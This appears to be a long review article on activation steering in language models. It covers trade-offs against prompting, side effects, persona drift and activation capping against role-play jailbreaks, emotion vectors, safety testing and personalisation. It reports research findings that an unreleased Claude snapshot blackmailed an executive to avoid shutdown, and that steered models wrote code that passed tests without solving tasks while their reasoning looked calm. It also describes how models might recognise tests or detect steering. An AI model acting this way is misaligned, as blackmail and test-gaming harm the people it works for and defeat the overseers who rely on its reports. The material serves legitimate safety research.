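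As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then began repeating a few words associated with the target property. The invented facts are harder to notice than the repetition because the summary still reads well. Sentiment vectors caused more invented facts than reading-difficulty vectors did. Strong steering degraded larger models' summaries less.

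The simplest remedy is to lower the steering strength and add a written instruction to make up for the lost effect. On Gemma 3 12B, moving the average sentiment score from neutral to about 0.5 took a strength of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but only 0.5 with a matching instruction. Braun and colleagues found this combination the best compromise at moderate strengths, but at high strengths it could damage the text more than steering alone. The instruction by itself had almost no effect on quality, and on larger models it controlled the summaries about as well as a vector did.

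Conditional steering addresses the same problem by skipping tokens that need no push. Braun and colleagues measured how far the current activation $h$ had already moved from the negative average $\bar{h}^-$ towards the positive one:

$$t = \frac{(h - \bar{h}^-)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The value $t$ is 0 at the negative average and 1 at the positive average, and the program steers only when $t$ is at most 1. In the earlier example with "glad" and "sad", the activation (1, 2, 1) has a value of 0.4, so the program adds the vector. The activation (3, 2, 0), which already gives "glad" a probability of 95%, has a value of 1.4, so the program does not add it. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, this limit reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control, especially over reading difficulty.

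### Which behaviours respond

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared fifty behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, steering at one layer. GPT-4.1 scored how well each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The baseline prompt was "You are" followed by a description.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
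| Character types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth type, style and formatting, were mixed. Steering could produce double spacing, but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but the steered text was also poor in general. Its average relevance was 44, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models, and its coherence was 49, compared with about 88. Some of the low scores for characters may therefore reflect incoherent text rather than missing knowledge. Steering scored slightly higher on personality traits, but with these losses in relevance and coherence, so it was not better overall.

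The ranking is uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, peak scores were highest for character types and formatting and lower for personality traits and misalignment, which conflicts with the order in the table. Public figures came last in both analyses, so their last place is the safest conclusion.

In the same test, as steering strength increased, trait scores rose to a peak and then fell, while relevance and coherence declined throughout. In the case examined most closely, a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets still worked at higher strengths.

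### When one behaviour moves others

A vector can work as intended and still change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this entanglement. One cause is a mismatch in the training texts, as when the cheerful examples are also more informal. Another is that two concepts may have overlapping directions inside the model. If $v$ is the steering vector and $u$ is a direction of length 1 for another concept, steering at strength $\alpha$ moves the activation along $u$ by

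$$\alpha\,\|v\|\cos(u,v)$$

Adding a steering vector also moves the activation along a second direction unless the cosine between the two is zero. For example, if the cosine is 0.25, a vector of length 1 added at strength 8 moves the activation by 2 units along the second direction.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured entanglement in the aligned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five methods to steer refusal, hallucination or bias, and tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. Their entanglement score combines the changes on the $n$ datasets outside the target area:

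$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Large changes count heavily: if three scores change by 2 points and a fourth by 20, $E$ is about 10 points. Unlike in SteerScope's composite, an improvement on one test cannot cancel a loss on another. However, $E$ treats improvements and losses alike, so a high value does not always mean damage.

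Reasoning changed by less than 2 points on average. The largest changes were in moral and political judgements and in social behaviour, a category that includes flattery, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations. These changes were more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. Individual losses in social behaviour reached 76%. A developer who checks a steered model only on reasoning or knowledge benchmarks would probably miss these changes.

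Some side effects of steering are hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more with left-leaning statements and Llama more with right-leaning ones. Reducing one form of bias in Qwen could increase another. Side effects also depend on the method. Two methods that reduced invented facts in Llama had opposite effects on its faithfulness to a supplied text. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering for a harmless trait can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, though a corrected vector reduced this effect while keeping the trait.

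Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models pack more concepts into their activations than there are dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. Measuring overlap does not yet predict the damage very well. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Ding and colleagues found that the CAA and ITI refusal vectors overlapped almost equally with a direction for general ability (cosines of 0.078 and 0.086), but accuracy on unrelated tests rose by 1.5 points with CAA and fell by 11 with ITI.

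Entanglement may also be milder for simple properties of text. In the summarisation study, steering one property generally did not change the other measured properties, except that toxicity vectors made the sentiment more negative.

Steering fewer coordinates should reduce entanglement, because a full vector also changes coordinates unrelated to the target. By changing at most 100 coordinates, Feng and colleagues raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests from 78.2% to 84.0%. The best earlier steering method reached 82.1%, and steering randomly chosen coordinates reached only 79.1%, so the choice of coordinates matters. But Feng and colleagues steered for these tasks, so the gains do not show that unrelated behaviour changes less.

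Siu and colleagues tested two remedies for entanglement. Their standard setup rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Removing this limit made steering more effective against hallucination, but often more than doubled the entanglement.

They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added only a little entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because the questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition was met too often. Some damage remained even when the condition worked. Llama became more biased and did worse on moral questions after conditional steering against one type of hallucination.

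### Checks before relying on a vector

A developer can test for most of these failures before using a vector in an assistant.

1. Check that the training pairs agree. For each pair, subtract the negative activation from the positive one, then compute the cosine between this difference and the steering vector. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that closer agreement went with better steering on every measure of success. The size of the gap between positive and negative examples is no substitute. Across Bas and Novak's fifty behaviours, it had a correlation of only −0.05 with the trait score.

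2. Choose the layer and strength on one set of requests, then test them unchanged on another. Include a written instruction alone and the same instruction with a weak vector.

3. Count how many individual requests move the wrong way. If 20 out of 200 do, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%. For multiple-choice tests, swap the answer letters and run them again.

4. Repeat the test with the system prompt, languages and reply formats that the assistant will actually use. Run the unsteered model under the same conditions and compare the gains, since a ratio of raw scores can make a weak vector look robust.

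5. Test behaviour far from the target. This should include refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, agreement with a user's mistakes, and political and moral questions, as well as the usual benchmarks. Look at each result separately before averaging them.

6. Compare some longer replies with their source texts. Automatic scores for fluency will not catch an invented event in a well-written summary.

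7. Run the tests again after changing the model. In three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Siu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods was fairly stable, but the size of the effects was not. Between model families, even the direction of a side effect could change.

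## What can steering do for an aligned model that a prompt cannot?

A good prompt scores higher than steering on average across hundreds of concepts, but steering may still be better for particular jobs. Ostermann and colleagues argue that it suits changes that are local, conditional or temporary. They compare it with prompting and fine-tuning on eight criteria. Four concern the result: reliability, generalisation to new settings, specificity (changing the target behaviour and little else) and composability (combining several changes). The other four are practical: compute, data, usability and reversibility. They rate steering well on specificity, efficiency and reversibility, but find that it offers weaker guarantees about the model's overall behaviour. They base these ratings on other people's papers and call them indicative.

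Some of these advantages distinguish steering from fine-tuning more than from prompting. Deleting a sentence from a system prompt is as easy as setting a steering strength to zero, and an instruction can also be conditional ("If the user seems upset, answer gently"). The side effects that SteerScope measured also cast doubt on the good rating for specificity.

A prompt can specify only roughly how strong a behaviour should be. Users can also write text that works against a prompted instruction, since the instruction is also text in the model's input. In some experiments, asking for the behaviour would spoil the result.

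### Setting a degree

Steering strength is a number, so a developer can raise it by a tenth, whereas words in a prompt such as "slightly" and "somewhat" are hard to tell apart. Fine control is one of the few uses of steering for which there is direct evidence about prompting, since *DIAL* found that prompts stating a numerical level did not provide it.

Being able to adjust steering strength is only useful if the output changes steadily with it, and whether it does depends on the behaviour. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two sizes of the aligned model OLMo 2 at ten strengths and correlated the strength with a judge's score for the target behaviour. Stronger steering generally produced more of the behaviour, but for toxicity the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.14, so changing the strength had little effect.

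Stronger steering can also produce a different kind of behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told three aligned models to act as an economist, a debugger or one of 48 similar characters, and then asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen 3 32B responded to the economist prompt that Alibaba had developed it. When steered moderately away from its usual assistant role, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma models switched to mystical, theatrical prose, which is no closer to how an economist would answer. The prompts were the same at every strength, so steering had an effect beyond that of the prompts, although a prompt that forbade any mention of being an AI might have had a similar effect.

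Developers therefore have to calibrate the steering strength for each behaviour. Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 produce texts with average reading difficulties of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A developer who wants 0.55 can try a strength of 1.25, but has no basis for guessing what a strength of 3 would do. The calibration also holds only on average. Tan and colleagues found that the same vector can have a strong effect on one request and the opposite effect on another.

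### Finding the assistant's usual position

Post-training teaches a model to respond as a helpful assistant, but a long conversation can move it away from that role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. To measure this drift, they looked for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, a language model wrote five system prompts, and the target model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how the character views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully they showed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not show it. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector for the role, or separate vectors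 for full and partial role-play when both occurred often enough.

Principal component analysis then found the directions along which these vectors differed most. The first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. With the most extreme roles set at 0 and 1, the models' default replies lay within 0.03 of one end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the other leading components.

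The Assistant Axis itself is a difference in means:

$$v = \bar{h}^{\text{default}} - \bar{h}^{\text{roles}}$$

The first term is the average activation for default replies, and the second is the average of the vectors for full role-play. Lu and colleagues recommend this version over the first component because, in another model, roles might differ most in some other way.

Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer base models as they completed "My job is to", the completions mentioned more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. Post-training apparently builds on helpful characters that the base model learned from its training text.

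### When conversations drift

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. They projected each reply's average activation onto the axis. The tested models stayed close to their usual position during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

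The model's drift depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than building up gradually. A numerical summary of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that position changed from the previous reply. A request for a checklist kept the model in its usual role, while an emotional disclosure or a demand to describe its inner experience moved it away. In one example, a user made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to their usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

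Distance from the assistant persona is associated with harmful answers but is not a precise measure of harm. The further a first turn had moved the model from that persona, the more often it gave harmful answers to an unrelated second question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude). But the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

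### Activation capping

Activation capping is a form of conditional steering that acts only when the activation leaves its usual range:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. The method therefore sets a floor, despite its name. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

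Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some from role-play. This is close to the average for default replies. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped eight adjacent layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama.

Capping was tested on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, here by asking the model to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% and did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A few settings slightly raised some of these scores.

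The reduction is large but leaves many harmful replies, since a jailbreak that works 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time after a 60% cut. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of tests, so the results may be slightly optimistic. Requests for a particular literary voice were among those that moved the models away from the assistant, so a novelist might find a capped model less useful. The four ability tests don't cover fiction or role-play.

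The clearest examples come from replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, withdrew from other people and spoke of leaving the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed the idea, while the capped model identified the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with others. In another, Qwen encouraged a user's belief in a discovery about AI consciousness, and capping led to more measured answers. There are only a handful of these cases, and the replays kept the user's messages the same, whereas a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

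All these comparisons are with the uncapped model. The models in the drift conversations had no system prompt, so the results do not show whether an instruction to watch for signs of distress, perhaps repeated every few turns, would have worked as well. The effect of capping may last longer than that of a prompt, because a cap applies the same rule to every token, however long the conversation gets. Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Li and colleagues that models follow a persona from a system prompt less closely within a few turns because they pay less attention to the prompt. It is still unclear whether capping works better in practice than a repeated instruction.

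### When someone else controls the prompt

Prompting has an obvious weakness against jailbreaks, because the attacker's text competes directly with the developer's. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) created a controlled version of this problem in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a malicious system prompt telling it either to hide its own mistake (such as missing a security flaw in a code review) or to be dismissive towards an upset user. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion by changing only the model's activations.

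A logistic regression classifier trained on 50 scenarios provides each direction. One method adds a fixed vector to every token. The other two change a token only if its position along the direction falls below the classifier's boundary between good and bad replies. Steer-to-Target moves such a token to a chosen point on the good side, and Steer-to-Mirror reflects it across the boundary. The table compares the three methods with capping when the boundary is 4, the target is 6 and the fixed vector has a length of 2.

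| Position before steering | Fixed vector | Capping | Steer-to-Target | Steer-to-Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fixed vector leaves the worst token on the wrong side of the boundary and pushes the good token further than necessary. Steer-to-Mirror makes its largest correction to the token furthest from the boundary.

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. At their best layers, they reached honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of about 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. Steer-to-Mirror preserved general abilities best, and the fixed vector damaged them most. In conversations of five or ten turns, the fixed vector also made the model repeat itself, both within a reply and from one turn to the next. The two selective methods caused much less repetition and kept the honesty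 or compassion.

Herbster and colleagues compare steering with two baselines, the same model with a good system prompt, which is the standard to reach, and the model with the malicious prompt and no steering. The experiment therefore tests whether steering can replace a missing good prompt. A developer could also add a correction after the malicious text, which would be the fairest comparison with steering. An attacker who can only write text can override that correction with more text, but has no equally direct way to cancel a change to the activations.

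### Experiments on behaviour that nobody can simply request

Steering can help a researcher find out why a model sometimes flatters users or cheats on a task. The researcher changes one internal factor, keeps the text the same and sees whether the behaviour changes. Prompting the model to flatter or cheat reveals little about the cause, because a model that complies may only be following the instruction.

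Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It automatically generates two contrasting groups of replies and computes a difference in means. Applying the resulting vector with negative strength suppresses the trait, which may help if fine-tuning has introduced it by accident.

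Steering with a difference in means at one layer is a weak alternative to prompting for producing a trait, since it scored far below the prompt in Heyman and Vandeputte's personality tests. Persona vectors seem more useful for monitoring. Lu and colleagues report that the vectors can be used to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning, which a prompt cannot do. But monitoring only reads the activations, so it is not a benefit of steering.

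Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate", from the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion without using the word itself or its synonyms. Each emotion's vector is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed from the vectors the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, to filter out differences unrelated to emotion.

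The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues offered the model pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. The "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303.

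The best-known result comes from a blackmail test described in The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. The model works as an email assistant and reads emails showing that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

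The same two vectors had similar effects on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. When steered more strongly towards "desperate", the model more often wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem, sometimes while its written reasoning looked calm and methodical. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning may therefore see no sign of what is driving its behaviour. The vectors' names describe the stories they came from, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the results do not show that the model feels anything.

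These experiments compare steered runs with unsteered ones, which is the right way to test causes. If a researcher wrote "you are desperate" in the prompt instead, the model might treat it as a cue for role-play. A developer who wanted to use the "calm" vector as a safeguard would need to compare it with an instruction such as "never threaten anyone". The safeguard would also have side effects, since steering towards positive emotions, including calm, made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from them made it harsher.

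The effect also depends on the steering strength. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the entire company. That left it with nothing to use as blackmail, so a test that counted only blackmail would show an improvement.

Emotion vectors may also be linked to wasted reasoning. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" were active in long passages where the model repeatedly checked the same answer. This is only a correlation, and steering against such a vector could remove useful checks as well as useless ones. To show an advantage, steering would have to save more tokens at the same accuracy than asking the model to reason briefly or lowering the reasoning-effort setting that some models have.

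### Steering as part of a safety test

Developers worry that a model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. They can state in the prompt that the situation is real, but the model may treat that statement as part of a test. With steering, they can find a direction in the model's activations for "this is a test", push the activations away from it, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. If it does, the ordinary test results were too favourable.

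The method assumes that the model cannot tell that someone has changed its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this on seven aligned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They added a vector for a concept such as "London" and asked the model whether anything had been injected. Without special training, the models reported an injection at most 8% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, named the right concept 71% of the time and raised no false alarms on unsteered runs.

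Training the models to detect the steering vector did not help them resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers, the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the originals incoherent, while the trained versions stayed fluent and wrote the wrong answer clearly.

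For now, a tester can expect most models of this size not to report steering, but newer and larger models need to be checked separately. A model that doesn't report steering may still have detected it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work that found signs of detection inside open models which did not reach their answers. A developer could also create the ability to report steering by accident, if the training data included examples of steered activations.

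Steering can also help testers find hidden behaviour. Herbster and colleagues used AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, and tried to get the models to disclose them. Steering with an honesty vector doubled the rate at which they discovered these behaviours. An auditor can also ask a model to be honest, so the vector's practical value depends on how much it adds to a carefully worded request.

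### Writing bad examples for safety classifiers

Many developers use a separate classifier to catch toxic, false or sycophantic replies. Training the classifier requires examples of such replies, which well-trained models rarely produce. Prompting a model for them means working against its safety training, so steering looks like a natural alternative.

Deshpande and colleagues compared steering with prompting directly. They took four sets of real training data and replaced the bad examples with generated ones. For the prompt baseline, they developed and refined adversarial prompts for each type of bad reply. For steering, they computed vectors from 128 contrasting pairs and generated data with OLMo 2 7B, using four methods at seven strengths. They then trained a classifier on each data set and tested it on real replies. They measured AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random bad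 reply above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Type of bad reply | Steered data sets that beat the prompted one, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 |
| Sycophantic | 8 |
| Hallucinated | 2 |
| Toxic | 0 |

Deshpande and colleagues emphasise that the best steered data set beat the prompted one for three of the four types. That comparison favours steering because it sets the best of 28 attempts against one. If all 29 data sets were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of the 28 would still win about 97% of the time. The counts in the table are more informative. If quality were equal, about 14 of the 28 steered data sets should beat the prompted one. By that standard, steering was typically better for unfaithful replies and worse for the other three types. Even for unfaithful replies, the classifiers performed only modestly, and the best AUROC with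 one of the methods was just under 0.70. Toxicity was as difficult to steer here as in Braun and colleagues' summaries.

As steering strength increased, the replies also became more similar to one another for seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. For sycophantic and unfaithful replies, data sets that showed the bad behaviour more strongly tended to produce worse classifiers (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57). A classifier trained on near-copies of one flattering reply will miss other kinds of flattery.

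Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the steering strength by the harmonic mean of three scores: how clearly the replies show the behaviour, how coherent they are and how much they vary. With one measure of variety, this mean had a correlation of 0.43 with the classifier's performance for sycophantic replies and 0.27 for unfaithful ones. In a smaller test that steered a single layer, the correlations were above 0.6. Developers can use the mean to discard poor settings quickly, but they should still train a classifier on the prompted data and compare the two classifiers.

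The smaller model was also the better source of bad examples. The 7B model gave a significantly better balance of the three qualities in eight of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the 32B model did in two. Two sizes from one model family are weak evidence about larger models in general, but a developer who needs bad examples might as well start with the smaller model, since it is cheaper to run.

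Among these uses, the best direct evidence that steering has an advantage over prompting is for fine control of degree and for producing examples of unfaithful text. Capping and the honesty vectors clearly change behaviour and are most promising where someone else controls the prompt, but they still need to be compared with a corrective instruction. Steering is also worth using in experiments on the causes of behaviour, even if a prompt could produce the same behaviour more easily, because prompting would address a different question.

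## Can activation steering give each user their own style and preferences?

The steering vectors described so far make the same change for every user. Personalisation means fitting a model to one person, usually by inferring their preferences from a user history of their past queries, texts or ratings. Fine-tuning a separate model for each user is awkward because new or infrequent users often have fewer than ten recorded interactions, and preferences can shift within days or even hours (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Fleet Pilot*). A developer can instead compute a new steering vector from a few texts without any training.

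Prompting has a different weakness because people find it hard to describe their own style. Most people could forward five of their emails more easily than explain what is typical of their writing. They may also not know how strong their preferences are. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, note that someone who likes luxury has no easy way to tell how much more they like it than the average person. Activation steering suits preferences like this, which vary in degree, because its strength is adjustable.

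However, a prompt can also include the user's past texts, so a personal vector is useful only if it works better than a prompt with a few well-chosen examples.

### Scoring a model against a user's own texts

Most of the research uses two public benchmarks, LaMP for short texts and LongLaMP for longer ones. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses six tasks from these benchmarks: news headlines, scholarly paper titles, paraphrased tweets, abstracts, reviews and longer posts on a given topic. In the headline task, the model receives an article and some of the author's earlier articles with their headlines. It then has to write the same headline the author did.

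The usual scores count how many words the two texts share. If the model's text has $a$ words, the real one has $b$, and they share $m$, then

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but $m$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

One headline in Du and colleagues' data is "I Still Stumble Over The Question, How Many Children Do You Have?" If a model wrote "The Question I Dread as a Parent", the two headlines would share three words out of 12 and 7, giving a ROUGE-1 score of 32. ROUGE-L would be 21 because only "the question" appears in the same order in both. The author might have been happy with the model's headline. Copying the article's first 19 words would require no knowledge of the author's style, but it would score 77 on both measures because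 the author took the headline from those words.

ROUGE therefore mixes style with content, and compares the output with only one of the many texts a user might have written. LaMP and LongLaMP also test a particular kind of personalisation, writing on someone's behalf. People who write very short messages may still want full explanations from an assistant, so their own texts are a poor guide to the replies they want.

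### One vector for each user

StyleVector, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares a user's texts with neutral ones. For each past request $x_i$, such as an email's subject line, the program takes the user's own text $y_i$ and asks a general language model to write another text $\hat{y}_i$ for the same request. It then runs the main model over both and averages the differences:

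$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of past texts and $h$ is the last token's activation at one chosen layer. Both texts respond to the same request, so much of the content should cancel out and leave the style. The program stores only this vector for each user and adds it at every token of a new reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the aligned model Llama 2 7B Chat, using neutral texts from GPT-3.5. Steering worked best from about layer 15 onwards, and a negative steering strength moved the text away from the user's style. Averaged over the six tasks, scores were about 8% higher than without personalisation, but the gains were very uneven. ROUGE-L rose by 26% for scholarly titles, 13% for tweets and only 0.2% for abstracts.

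Some of this gain may be unrelated to individual users. Unsteered Llama 2 scored only 10.9 on scholarly titles, while Llama 3 8B scored 38.8 in a later study, which suggests that Llama 2 often wrote more than a title. A vector computed from real titles could correct that in the same way for every author. Steering with a different author's vector would show how much of the gain depends on the individual author.

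### Separate vectors for different requests

Giving each user a single vector also assumes that they write in one style. Du and colleagues give the example of an author who wrote a reflective headline for an essay on parenthood, an informative one about a documentary, and an inspirational one about an earthquake. A vector averaged over all three may not suit any of them.

GLASS, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, combines a global vector for the user's general habits with local vectors for different kinds of request. For the global vector, a program runs the model over the user's past texts and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to convert the activation at each token into features. It averages the features over all tokens and decodes the result:

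$$v_G = W_d\,\bar{z} + b_d$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average activity of the features, and $W_d$ and $b_d$ are the decoder's weights. The idea is that sparse features separate style from topic better than raw activations do. When Chen and colleagues changed the length or topics of the histories, the scores fell less with SAE-based vectors than with ordinary ones.

The formula gives a reason to doubt this explanation. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the average gives the same result as averaging the decoded activations. An SAE is trained to reproduce activations, so $v_G$ should be close to the plain average of the user's activations, including information about topics. Yet the global vector alone scored 15.5 on headlines, compared with 13.6 for a plain average. The difference may come from whatever the SAE fails to reproduce, or from a better choice of layer and strength.

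For the local vectors, the program sorts the user's past requests into groups with similar vocabulary, which might separate formal emails from forum posts. For each group, it records the model's activations under two conditions. In the first, the model receives helpful examples from the same user and processes the text that the user wrote. In the second, it receives examples from other people and writes its own text. The group's vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations.

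When a new request arrives, GLASS finds the closest group, adds its local vector at a middle layer and adds the global vector at a higher one. Both vectors helped. On headlines, GLASS scored 16.4, compared with 15.5 without the local vectors and 13.8 without the global one. GLASS may have a small advantage in the comparison because it selects its helpful examples by ROUGE-L, which is also one of the main measures.

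### Matched contexts

StyleVector and GLASS both compare a user's text with a different text, so differences in content can still enter the vector. FleetPilot, Du and colleagues' method, keeps the text the same and changes only what comes before it. It runs the model twice on each past request and the user's answer, once after relevant examples from the user's own history and once after examples from other people. It then averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each run and subtracts the second average from the first.

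Heyman and Vandeputte used a similar comparison to measure the effect of an instruction. Here the difference measures how the user's history changes the way the model processes an answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may reflect more than preferences, since the two contexts can also differ in topic, length and facts.

FleetPilot measures this difference at two places within a layer. One is the residual stream after the attention part has added its result, $u$, and the other is the output of the feed-forward part, $g(u)$. During generation, the program adds a separate direction at each place:

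$$\tilde{u} = u + \alpha\, s_{\text{attn}}, \qquad \tilde{m} = g(\tilde{u}) + \beta\, s_{\text{mlp}}$$

The layer's output is $\tilde{u} + \tilde{m}$. The feed-forward part processes a residual stream that already includes the first change, so the result generally differs from adding both directions at the end of the layer. On headlines, steering at both locations scored 16.7, compared with 15.9 for steering only after attention. On abstracts, it beat the best single location by only 0.3 points.

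FleetPilot stores a pair of directions for each of a user's past interactions, together with the text of that interaction. For a new request, it finds the most similar entries and averages their directions, instead of using one fixed vector for the user. A request for a story about an earthquake would draw mainly on the user's earlier stories about disasters.

### What do the vectors add to the user's own examples?

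The table gives ROUGE-L scores from all three studies. Where a study tested several versions of a baseline, the table shows the best one. Fine-tuning covers methods that train on the histories, usually with separate LoRA weights for each user.

| Study and task | No personalisation | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | StyleVector | Newer steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: headlines | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | – |
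| Zhang and colleagues: scholarly titles | 10.9 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 13.7 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: tweets | 25.1 | 25.7 | 23.4 | 28.3 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: abstracts | 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.6 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: reviews | 13.8 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 14.5 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: topic writing | 13.0 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.6 | – |
| Chen and colleagues: headlines | 13.1 | 11.3 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 16.4 (GLASS) |
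| Chen and colleagues: scholarly titles | 38.8 | 19.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 | 43.0 (GLASS) |
| Chen and colleagues: reviews | 7.3 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 12.9 (GLASS) |
| Chen and colleagues: topic writing | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.5 (GLASS) |
| Du and colleagues: headlines | 13.0 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 (FleetPilot) |
| Du and colleagues: abstracts | 20.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 23.1 (FleetPilot) |

Steering has the highest or joint-highest score in every row. It ties with fine-tuning on headlines and with no personalisation on abstracts in Zhang and colleagues' study. Its lead over fine-tuning is small in several other rows. GLASS leads by 2.2 points on scholarly titles and by almost nothing on topic writing.

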